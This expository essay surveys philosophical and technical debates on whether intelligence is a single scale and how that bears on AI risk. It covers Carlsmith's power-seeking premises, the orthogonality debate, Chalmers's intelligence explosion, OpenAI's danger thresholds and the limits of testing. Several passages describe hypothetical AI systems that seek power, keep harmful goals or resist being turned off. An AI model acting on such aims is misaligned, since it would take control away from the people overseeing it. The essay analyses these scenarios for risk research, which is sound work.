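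The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that minds are specialised too. He argued in 2017 that a human brain is adapted to human life and would probably not survive for long in the body of an octopus. But he still thinks that minds can be compared. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) distinguishes skill at a task from intelligence, which it defines as how efficiently a system learns new skills. Suppose two programs play a new game equally well, one after 1,000 practice games and the other after 100 million. Chollet would call the first far more intelligent because it needed much less practice. Both quantities matter to AI risk, because skill determines what a system can do now and learning efficiency affects how soon it could do something new.

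### Realists and pluralists

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that disagreements like these often come from unstated views of what intelligence is. Intelligence realists think that one universal process makes any system intelligent, and that scientists can discover this process and rank systems by how closely they approximate it. Intelligence pluralists think that there are many kinds of intelligence, that each makes sense only in its own context, and that comparing unlike systems is impossible or meaningless.

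Realists and pluralists disagree about how to describe the desert ant. The ant returns to its nest by keeping track of the distance and direction it has travelled, which works well in a flat desert but would work badly in a forest. A realist says that ants and hikers have different methods for the same problem, finding a good route. A pluralist replies that "finding a good route" is an observer's description, and that the ant and the hiker face different problems because they are different creatures in different places.

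Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge a problem with pluralism. If every way of thinking that suits its surroundings is a form of intelligence, then every surviving species is intelligent, and the word no longer distinguishes anything. They suggest that researchers might do better to ask about other properties, such as danger. A pluralist who took this advice could still worry about AI, and would only have to stop describing the worry as one about greater intelligence.

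They nevertheless expect realists to see superintelligence as the main risk and pluralists to see many separate threats that need separate solutions. That may describe many researchers accurately, but neither view requires it. A pluralist can believe that one system will have enough different abilities to take control, and a realist can believe that superintelligence is centuries away. The labels are also hard to apply. Oldenburg and colleagues cite Chollet's puzzle test, ARC, as an example of the realist approach, although Chollet thinks minds are specialised. They do say that the two positions are ends of a continuum. Neither position has any connection with heredity, because a universal process for solving problems could run on a computer and would not explain why people's test scores differ.

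### Hanson's "betterness explosion"

The economist Robin Hanson objects instead that "intelligence" may mean no more than being good at things. He argued this in a 2011 blog post, "The Betterness Explosion". *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, by Hanania, lists the post among Hanson's main pieces in a long debate with Yudkowsky. Hanson imagines someone who discovers a general theory of betterness and uses it to become better at everything, including improving the theory. After several rounds, he is so much better than everyone else that he can take over the world. Hanson means this to sound silly, because nobody expects to find a single theory that improves jokes, armies and hairstyles. He suspects that an intelligence explosion is the same story, with "betterness" replaced by a more respectable word.

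If he is right about the word, an explanation that uses it is empty. "The system will be good at persuasion because it is highly intelligent" would mean that it will be good at persuasion because it is good at many things. Writers who infer a dangerous ability from harmless ones would then need another reason to think that the abilities share a cause.

The comparison with an AI system is not quite fair, because training a larger language model on more text usually makes it better at translation, programming and answering medical questions all at once. Nobody knows a procedure that does this for jokes, armies and hairstyles. Whether such improvements could feed on themselves is a separate question, and a forecaster doesn't need a theory of intelligence to study how much a system that was better at designing AI systems would help with that job. Hanson doesn't deny that machines may come to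 do nearly all mental work better than people, but he doubts that a single small project could race ahead of the rest of the world.

### Two meanings in one argument

A different objection concerns the logic of the argument for AI risk. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
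2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom calls the claim about goals the orthogonality thesis. The argument depends on something like it, because otherwise we could hope that a system clever enough to escape our control would also be wise enough to treat us well.

An argument fails if a word it relies on changes meaning partway through. Doctors can prescribe antibiotics, and a history teacher with a PhD is a doctor, but it doesn't follow that she can prescribe antibiotics. Müller and Cannon think "intelligence" changes meaning in the same way in the case for AI risk. In the claim about control, it means general intelligence, the kind humans have but more of it. In the claim about goals, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find effective means to a given end. They think both claims are true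 on these readings, but that the conclusion doesn't follow from them.

They then try to repair the argument by using one meaning throughout. Suppose that meaning is general intelligence. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons. A man brought up to count grains of sand might decide that this was a waste of his life. A system that greatly exceeded people in virtually every cognitive domain should be able to reflect on its goals too, so it's no longer clear that it could have just any goal.

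Now suppose "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence. Programs such as AlphaGo are already superhuman at winning a game, and they are harmless because they consider nothing outside it. To become dangerous, a Go program would have to step back and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who works out how to follow an order, with a general, who keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may choose to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a program that could step back like the general could also ask whether winning at Go matters. They find it arbitrary that writers on AI risk allow the program to think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but not to conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one.

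Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that the program could consider whether keeping promises is better. But being able to consider an idea doesn't mean being able to conclude that it's true. A highly intelligent system could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would help it reject the idea. If the program's only goal is to win at Go, "better" means "leads to more wins" to it, so it would be right to conclude that keeping a promise that has no effect on its games is not better.

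Häggström also explains why reflection might leave a goal unchanged. An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It can judge the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to. Changing its goal would usually lead to fewer, so it doesn't change. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful AI threatens to smash it and every paperclip in reach unless it adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. Changing the goal now leads to more paperclips, so the AI changes it.

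Müller and Cannon could answer that people don't reflect in this way. A lawyer who wonders whether to give up the law weighs her career against other goals, such as her health and her children, rather than asking which choice would be best for it. An AI system that learned from human writing might be more like her than like the paperclip maker. But having several goals doesn't guarantee that reflection will improve them, since a gangster can also reflect on his goals and give up revenge because it's bad for business.

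So it matters whether reflection leads every sufficiently intelligent mind towards the same good goals. Häggström accepts that this would undermine his case. He says it would require that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and that knowing them would compel the agent to act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims. Häggström doubts that all three hold but doesn't rule it out, so he treats the possibility as a reason to lower the estimated risk, though not to zero. Even if all three were true, we might not be safe. Bostrom considered the possibility that morality requires producing as much pleasure as possible, in which case a perfectly moral machine might convert us into something that feels pleasure more efficiently.

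The argument for AI risk needs a weaker premise than the one Müller and Cannon attack. It needs only a real chance that some system capable of taking control would have harmful goals and keep them. The size of that chance is an open question. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for treating a clever and hostile AI as likely because it is possible. This objection seems more damaging than the one about two meanings of "intelligence", because Bostrom's reasons for thinking that an intelligent system can lack good motives don't show how often one will. Showing that requires arguments about how developers train AI systems and what goals the training produces.

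Müller and Cannon think that a highly capable system with only instrumental intelligence could do significant, perhaps catastrophic, damage if people designed or used it badly. They also say that their analysis could be wrong and that the stakes justify more work on the question.

### Who decides what counts as AGI

Several people who study the ethics of AI object that definitions of AGI present political choices as technical ones. *Unsocial Intelligence* compares definitions and finds that they are based on quite different ideas of what is valuable. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which includes a nanny's childcare but may exclude a parent's. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing whether a machine can turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder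 of Apple, suggested sending a machine into an ordinary American home to make a cup of coffee. A program that only trades shares could pass Suleyman's test but not Wozniak's, which requires handling physical objects.

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the shared word creates an "illusion of consensus", so that people who want different things believe they are working towards the same one. They also object to definitions that claim to be neutral, among which they include universal intelligence. They recommend that researchers pursue several specific goals, say why each is worthwhile, and include more people in choosing them.

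They are right that the choice of definition matters. Two forecasters can agree about everything AI will be able to do in 2030 and still disagree about whether AGI will exist by then. But even if the definition depends on values, whether an AI meets it can still be a factual question. Under Wozniak's test, for example, whether the machine made the coffee doesn't depend on anyone's politics.

Writers on AI risk also make a choice based on values when they focus on hacking and persuasion and ignore the ability to make coffee, because they want people to survive and stay in control. Similarly, a fire inspector checks the wiring and exits and ignores the wallpaper. That would be a problem only if the inspector claimed to be measuring the quality of the building.

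### The claim that AGI is already here

In early 2026, *Nature* published a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that machines already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. According to *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy website Daily Nous, they informally define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary, but say we recognise clear cases without one, since people have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't. We judge other people by their conversation and how they solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues think we should judge machines the same way.

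Critics object that language models need vast amounts of data, while children learn concepts from a few examples. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who needed ten years is as good as one who needed a single year. This conflicts with Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency at learning. The two masters are equally skilled at chess, but on his view the faster learner is more intelligent. So both sides can accept the same facts about the models and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

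Philosophers who commented on the report at Daily Nous had other objections. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, and then call it biased to require a body, although controlling a body is one of the things humans do. Tim Maudlin thought behaviour could never settle whether something is intelligent. In principle, a huge table listing a good reply to every possible message could pass any typed test, and no one would call the table intelligent. When we judge a person, he argued, we also know that the answers came from a human brain.

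Maudlin's table is a good reason not to define intelligence by behaviour alone, but it doesn't make a machine any safer. If the table contained working instructions for breaking into a bank's computers, a thief could follow them and get the money. Maudlin's objection is therefore about whether the system deserves to be called intelligent, not whether it is dangerous.

If Chen and colleagues are right, general intelligence has arrived without people losing control, so general intelligence in their sense can't be enough for a takeover. One possible reason is that, as they say, intelligence doesn't require a system to form its own goals. They compare language models to the Oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. A system that set and pursued its own goals would raise questions that the oracle doesn't.

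### When one mind exceeds another

Kelly's conclusion that "smarter than humans" is meaningless doesn't follow from his claim that intelligence has many dimensions. The computer scientist Ed Felten makes this point in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. He observes that playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting, but every centre fielder in the major leagues is vastly better at it than he is, because each of them is far better at every one of those skills.

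This is dominance, the relation by which Cara ranked above Ada and Ben. Suppose a tester scores two AI systems and a person out of 10 on three abilities.

| | Planning | Persuasion | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| System B | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| Person | 5 | 6 | 4 |

System A leads the person by 4, 2 and 5 points. With weights w₁, w₂ and w₃, its total lead is 4w₁ + 2w₂ + 5w₃, which is positive for any positive weights. So a critic and a defender of the case for AI risk must agree that System A is ahead, however much they disagree about the importance of persuasion.

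System B's lead over the person is 4w₁ − 4w₂ + 5w₃. With equal weights, B scores 6.7 and the person scores 5. If persuasion counts for 60% and the others for 20% each, B scores 4.8 and the person scores 5.4. If planning and programming have equal weights, the person scores higher once persuasion counts for more than about 53%. So we can't say whether B is "more intelligent" than the person without first choosing the weights.

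Some of the objections to scales don't affect dominance either. A tester could stretch the top of the programming scale, so that 9 became 90 and 4 stayed at 4, and System A would still be ahead on every ability. The formula could penalise severe weaknesses, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest, and A would still get the higher total, provided that doing better at something never lowers the total. Häggström uses the same idea when he says that increasing an agent's intelligence means raising it on at least one dimension without lowering it on any other.

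The critics are right that dominance becomes rare as the list of abilities grows. If two minds were equally likely to lead on each ability, and their abilities were unrelated, one of them would lead on all of three abilities a quarter of the time. With ten abilities, this would happen about once in 500 times. Dominance is more common when abilities are related, which is how GPT-5 could equal or beat GPT-4 on all ten components of Hendrycks and colleagues' test. But people don't dominate squirrels on a list of everything that any mind can do, and an AI system is unlikely ever to dominate people on such a list.

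If Kelly is right that squirrels remember acorns better than we do, we don't exceed squirrels in every ability. But a developer who wants to cut down a wood and build houses needs to raise money, get planning permission and use a chainsaw. People are better than squirrels at all of these, and the squirrels' memory for acorns doesn't help them keep the wood. Similarly, an AI system could lack many human abilities and still be better than people at everything that mattered in a particular contest with them.

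## Arguments for AI risk that need no scale

An AI system that could beat people at everything that mattered in a contest for control would be dangerous whether or not anyone could say how intelligent it was. Several writers have based the case for AI risk on specific abilities, and some hardly need the word "intelligence". Their arguments can still reintroduce a scale, usually in a premise about how fast abilities will grow or how many of them a system will have.

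### Six premises about power

The most careful argument of this kind is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith uses "intelligence" as a label for a loose cluster of abilities such as planning, learning, communicating and remembering. He adds that "very little will rest on the term", so readers who dislike the word can replace it with the list. He accepts that the abilities don't reduce to one dimension, but he thinks we can still compare minds, just as we can prefer a mansion to a shack although houses differ in many ways.

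His argument is about systems with three properties:

- **Advanced capability.** The system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion.
- **Agentic planning.** It makes and carries out plans to achieve objectives, using a model of the world.
- **Strategic awareness.** Its model is accurate enough to represent what it would gain from having power over people. It could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if someone tried to turn it off.

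Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". AlphaGo plans, but its model covers only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. An APS system doesn't have to be an AGI or a superintelligence, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together.

The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each percentage is the probability he gave that premise in 2021, assuming the earlier premises are true.

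1. People will be able to build APS systems and will be able to afford it (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive enough to use (40%).
4. Some of these systems will seek power in ways that do great damage, of more than a trillion dollars in total (65%).
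5. This will go so far that nearly all of humanity permanently loses power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith called the estimate highly unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any objective, so a system that plans well may seek these forms of power whatever its objective is. Carlsmith contrasts such a system with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't work against the people cleaning it up.

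None of the premises requires ranking minds. The first compares AI systems with people one task at a time, and many of these comparisons have a clear answer. For example, a hacker either gets into a network or doesn't. Some tasks combine several smaller ones. A lawyer who can persuade juries may fail to persuade teenagers, so "better at persuasion" can be as vague as "more intelligent". But a researcher can divide persuasion into smaller tasks until each comparison is clear, and doesn't need to combine the results.

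A scale is most likely to return in the fifth premise. Carlsmith deliberately made his definition broad enough to include systems that might not be very threatening, and he doubts that any threshold of ability is both necessary and sufficient for danger. So a reader has to estimate how much power could be taken by systems that only just meet the definition. Carlsmith's introduction describes a worry about agents "much more intelligent" than humans, and a reader with that picture in mind may give a higher estimate than the definition supports. He acknowledges that the picture may require machines to take over more of human thinking than his definition does.

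He also gives a good reason not to infer power from rank. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled what happens to mice. Without the ranking, Carlsmith's argument is longer and easier to dispute, since a critic can reject one premise and accept the rest. It also depends on the period, because different tasks bring power at different times. If companies made their networks much more secure, for example, skill at hacking would bring less power.

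### A few abilities, or only one

Carlsmith doesn't say how many powerful tasks a system must be good at. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, writes that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it is superior to humans "in a few strategic domains". He doesn't defend this claim in the paper, which is mainly about how to rank human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence. He writes that some people have more general ability than others, and cites g. He also argues that people aren't generally intelligent, since no human could learn to tell from a picture of someone's retina whether that person smokes, as some programs can. He concludes that human-level AI ranks at or below AGI, and that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. A reader can reject all of this and still accept the claim about strategic domains.

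The physician and retired US Air Force colonel John Sotos takes the idea further in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). He uses "savant" for any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains, such as a pocket calculator or a program that predicts how proteins fold. He separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it acts, such as weapons, laboratories and words. Joseph Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security apparatus, which killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. He could not have done this in Switzerland. So Sotos thinks the most urgent danger comes from malevolent people who use savant programs to design a microbe that causes a pandemic.

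He supports this with a calculation. Suppose N people are each able to end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year. If they act independently, the chance that civilisation lasts t years is (1 − P) raised to the power N × t. It falls to one half when

t = ln 0.5 ÷ (N × ln(1 − P))

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a P of one in a million, this median lifetime is 231 years. Adding a superintelligence with the same P raises N to 3,001 and shortens the lifetime by only 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the lifetime is about 23 years, and adding the superintelligence shortens it by less than seven hours.

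The result depends heavily on giving the machine the same P as a biologist. Sotos also considers a more dangerous machine with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, equivalent to 50,000 biologists. If only 3,000 biologists are able to end civilisation, adding this machine cuts civilisation's median lifetime from 231 years to about 13. The machine would matter much less if tens of thousands of people already had that ability. Sotos expects that world to arrive first, but this is a forecast about biology that the formula doesn't support.

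He also argues that savant programs for biology must arrive before a superintelligence, because a superintelligence by definition excels at biology. But one system might learn biology at the same time as everything else, as language models learned translation and programming together.

Sotos's argument depends least on ranking minds, but it reaches a different conclusion, that the danger comes from people with harmful aims. A program that predicts protein folding has no aims and wouldn't resist being switched off. A writer who worries about losing control of AI has to assume that it has planning and strategic awareness as well as a narrow ability, which is why Carlsmith included them.

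### Thresholds for particular dangers

AI developers use lists of specific abilities to decide when a model needs extra precautions. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's list, the Preparedness Framework, tracks three kinds of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. Each has a level called High and a more serious one called Critical.

A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at this level.

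This threshold doesn't depend on any claim about how intelligent Astra is. The definition doesn't include Astra's score of 167 on Epoch AI's index, and a model with a lower score could still reach the threshold. The test can also be decisive, because a model that breaks into a well-defended system has demonstrated that ability.

OpenAI still decides which dangers to track, and it judges its own models. It tracked persuasion under an earlier version of the framework, but dropped it in 2025 and said it would deal with the risk in other ways. Bostrom's list of abilities that matter in a struggle for power includes manipulating people. So the developer has to make the same kind of choice as the head teacher, but about which subjects to examine at all.

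Thresholds also give less warning than a scale that predicted every ability would. A developer who tests for each danger separately may learn about an ability only when a finished model has it. The developer can test earlier versions and look for lower levels of the ability, but measuring those levels requires a scale for that ability.

### Better than people at almost everything

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. A driver predicts that a traffic light is about to change and steers by choosing the turns that lead to the airport. They define a superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering problem, except those where there is little room to do better than people, such as noughts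 and crosses, which an ordinary adult can already play perfectly.

Prediction is easier to compare than intelligence. If one forecaster gives rain a probability of 90% and another gives it 60%, and it rains, the first did better, and over thousands of days one of them will usually have the better record. Steering is harder to compare because two minds may have different goals, and a fair comparison has to give them the same one.

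The phrase "almost every" brings back part of the old difficulty, because someone has to decide what counts as one kind of problem and how many exceptions a superintelligence may have. But if a machine outperforms people on nearly every kind of problem, these decisions hardly affect whether it ranks above them.

The drawback is that the definition describes a far more capable system than Carlsmith's does. A mind much better than people at steering almost any situation would presumably be better at steering a conflict with them, so the step from "cleverer" to "in control" almost follows from the definition. The argument instead needs support for the claim that anyone can build such a mind, which sceptics will question and the definition doesn't help to establish.

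Genewein and colleagues also define superintelligence by breadth. They mean a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010. They limit the technology because people with better tools can do more, and without a limit the experts could build a superintelligence and have it solve the problem. The definition doesn't depend on the continuum of intelligence they describe, because the system either outperforms the experts on a task or doesn't.

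Some of the advantages they list for machines have little to do with ranking minds either. People can copy a program together with everything it has learned, run it faster on better hardware, and pause it without harm. A merely competent system with these advantages could do an enormous amount of work.

### A capacity that improves itself

Arguments about an intelligence explosion are harder to make without a scale, because something has to grow. The philosopher David Chalmers saw this problem, and *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) begins with a version of the argument that uses a scale. It defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Its main premise is the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

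If each machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. But if the gain halves with each generation, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain will never exceed about 21%.

Chalmers then replaces intelligence with two specific capacities, G and H. (His G is not Spearman's g.) He needs three assumptions:

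- Increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G, so G is self-amplifying.
- People can create systems with more G than they have themselves.
- A large enough increase in G always brings some increase in H, a capacity that people care about.

G could be programming ability, for example, and H could be some kind of reasoning. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, that programmer can build a better one still, and reasoning will improve as programming ability does. Chalmers concludes that both capacities will explode unless something prevents it, such as a war or a decision to stop.

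This version doesn't assume general intelligence, so a forecaster has to show that each capacity H that matters, such as doing science or waging war, rises with G. The original took that for granted. Chalmers calls it a substantive open question, and thinks the link is more plausible for science than for happiness. He also says it would be enough for G to rise with the ability to create systems that have H. An excellent programmer with no gift for diplomacy, for example, might still build a system that is good at it.

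Chalmers's proof still uses a scale, because it gives each system a number for G and compares ratios. Suppose successive systems score 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The second system has ten times as much G as the first, and its successor has ten times as much as the first system's successor, so proportionality holds. If we measure the same systems by the logarithms of these scores, they score 1, 2, 3 and 4. The second system now has twice as much G as the first, but its successor has only 1.5 times as much as the first system's successor, so proportionality fails. Chalmers notices this problem and says that the argument needs a measure close to our intuitive idea of intelligence. His reformulation therefore avoids ranking whole minds but still needs a unit for one ability.

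### What could grow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the Vanderbilt philosopher David Thorstad points out that anyone who predicts a singularity has to name the quantity that will grow. He grants general intelligence for the sake of argument and disputes the claims about growth.

Chalmers supported the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He said that a fairly small difference in design ability separated inventing a computer from inventing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the start of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent systems. This is a good objection to the version of the thesis about intelligence, but it is weaker against the version about G, which concerns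 design ability directly.

Thorstad's main evidence is that new ideas get harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, after adjusting for inflation, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they had to spend far more to keep up. Thorstad expects AI research to slow too, because the problems get harder no matter who works on them. These figures are based on counts of drugs, transistors and dollars, so they don't require a measure of intelligence.

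Thorstad relies on a scale elsewhere, when he says that exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear gains in performance and gives chess ratings as an example. But in the chess rating system, every 400 points of advantage multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten. A program whose rating rises steadily is therefore increasing its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Sceptics who say that ability is growing slowly need to justify their scale as much as believers who say it is growing fast.

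A feedback loop can avoid this difficulty if the quantity that grows has a natural unit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computing power developers need to train a model to a given level, so "twice as efficient" means needing half the computing power. For example, the computing power needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

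An increase in efficiency affects later progress in two ways. Earlier discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and the same computers can train a better model, which helps researchers find the next improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much the amount of improvement per year rises when efficiency rises by 1%, with the number of people and chips fixed. If it rises by more than 1%, efficiency will grow at an increasing percentage rate, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. If it rises by less than 1%, growth will slow.

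Suppose earlier discoveries contribute 0.4% and better models contribute 0.3%. The total is 0.7%, so growth slows. If better models contributed 0.7% instead, the total would be 1.1% and growth would accelerate.

A model's capability is a link in this loop, but the choice of scale for measuring it doesn't affect the result. Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency raises a model's capability score by 2%, and each 1% on the score raises yearly improvement by 0.15%. Better models then contribute 2 × 0.15%, or 0.3%. If someone squares all the scores, the same rise in efficiency raises the score by about 4%, but each 1% is worth only half as much, 0.075%, so the contribution is still 0.3%. Any other smooth rescaling that keeps the models in the same order gives the same result. A model may also help through several separate abilities, whose contributions add up.

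So this kind of acceleration can happen even if intelligence has no correct unit and is not a single ability. Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate whether it is happening, using Epoch AI's index. They calculate that one extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the actual gain per point has been about 9% since companies released coding agents, which are programs that write and run software with little supervision. Making the index's points half as large would roughly halve both figures, so the actual gain would still be below the threshold.

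They conclude that the loop was probably not self-sustaining in September 2026, but that the return has been rising and an acceleration in the near future remains possible. The 9% figure is rough because it comes from reports about engineers, and companies publish little about how much they spend on each part of their research. They found no data on how much computing power companies use to run AI systems that do research.

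Task length is another candidate for the quantity that grows. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Hours are a real unit, and the measure is useful to employers. But a two-day task isn't necessarily twice as hard as a one-day task, because it may consist of more of the same work. A model that became reliable enough to notice and correct its own mistakes might complete tasks of any length. Its task length would then be infinite, although its ability to find new algorithms might have improved very little. METR (2026), in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

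OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement uses calendar time instead. One way for a model to reach it is to produce a jump as large as the one between OpenAI's earlier models o1 and o3 in about a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Elapsed time is easy to measure, but judging whether the two jumps are equally large requires at least a rough scale of ability.

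Even a real acceleration might not be dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that affect the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow ones, so AI could rapidly get better at making programs run faster while hardly improving at politics or business. The gap between narrow and broad abilities is the same as the gap between Chalmers's G and H. The general factor among AI models is some evidence that this gap is small, but the cause of that factor is unclear.

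The acceleration could also be brief. Thorstad gives an example in which nine-tenths of the steps in a process get enormously faster but the remaining tenth can't, so the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. An intelligence explosion could stop early for a reason like this even if machines did all the research, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

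### Testing a system of undefined scope

The danger from AI is easier to test for when its abilities are specific, but only if somebody knows what to look for. Gebru and Torres build an objection on this that doesn't depend on their history of eugenics. They argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application by standard methods, but cannot adequately test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks instead. The AI Now Institute's *DeepMind's 145-page paper on AGI safety may not convince skeptics* reports a similar complaint from Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry. She thinks AGI is too ill-defined for anyone to evaluate with scientific rigour.

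If a bank tests a cheque-reading program on 30,000 cheques and it makes no mistakes, the bank can be about 95% confident that the program misreads fewer than one in 10,000. But this works only because the test cheques are like the ones customers will bring in. Nobody can collect a fair sample of everything people will ask a general-purpose assistant to do, so a million good answers would be weak evidence of how it would behave in a situation the testers hadn't imagined.

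AI risk writers can accept all of this, and Carlsmith's third premise relies on much the same difficulty. Developers need systems that won't seek power on any input they meet in use, but they can test only some of those inputs beforehand. Gebru and Torres conclude that AGI is a misguided goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that superintelligence would kill everyone. Each pair wants companies to stop trying to build the system it criticizes, but they disagree about whether that system is a real prospect or a product of hype. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal* also gives AI researchers a particular duty to separate hype from reality, because companies quickly turn the researchers' work into products that affect billions of people.

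One reply is that even if AGI is undefined, testers can check whether a particular program, such as GPT-6 Astra, breaks into computers or helps with weapons. That is a fair reply for the dangers they test for. But while a successful attack proves that the model has the ability, a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or the wrong tools.

Another reply is that people already rely on things they can't test in every situation, including one another. Employers can't examine how a new accountant would behave in every possible crisis, so they limit who can sign cheques and have someone else check the accounts. Developers can similarly restrict what an AI system may do, and Sotos's advice to protect dangerous equipment works no matter who or what tries to use it. The comparison is imperfect because employers know a lot about how people usually behave, while a system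 with strange intelligence may fail in unexpected ways.

A well-defined task doesn't make a system safe. A program that designs toxic molecules has a clear purpose, and engineers could show that it works extremely well. Gebru and Torres's proposal makes testing easier, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are acceptable.

A company can also define a narrow task for a general model. A hospital might use one only to summarise patients' notes and test it thoroughly on that task, which would answer most of the objection for the hospital. But the model would still have its other abilities, and someone who got around the hospital's restrictions could use it for things nobody there had tested.
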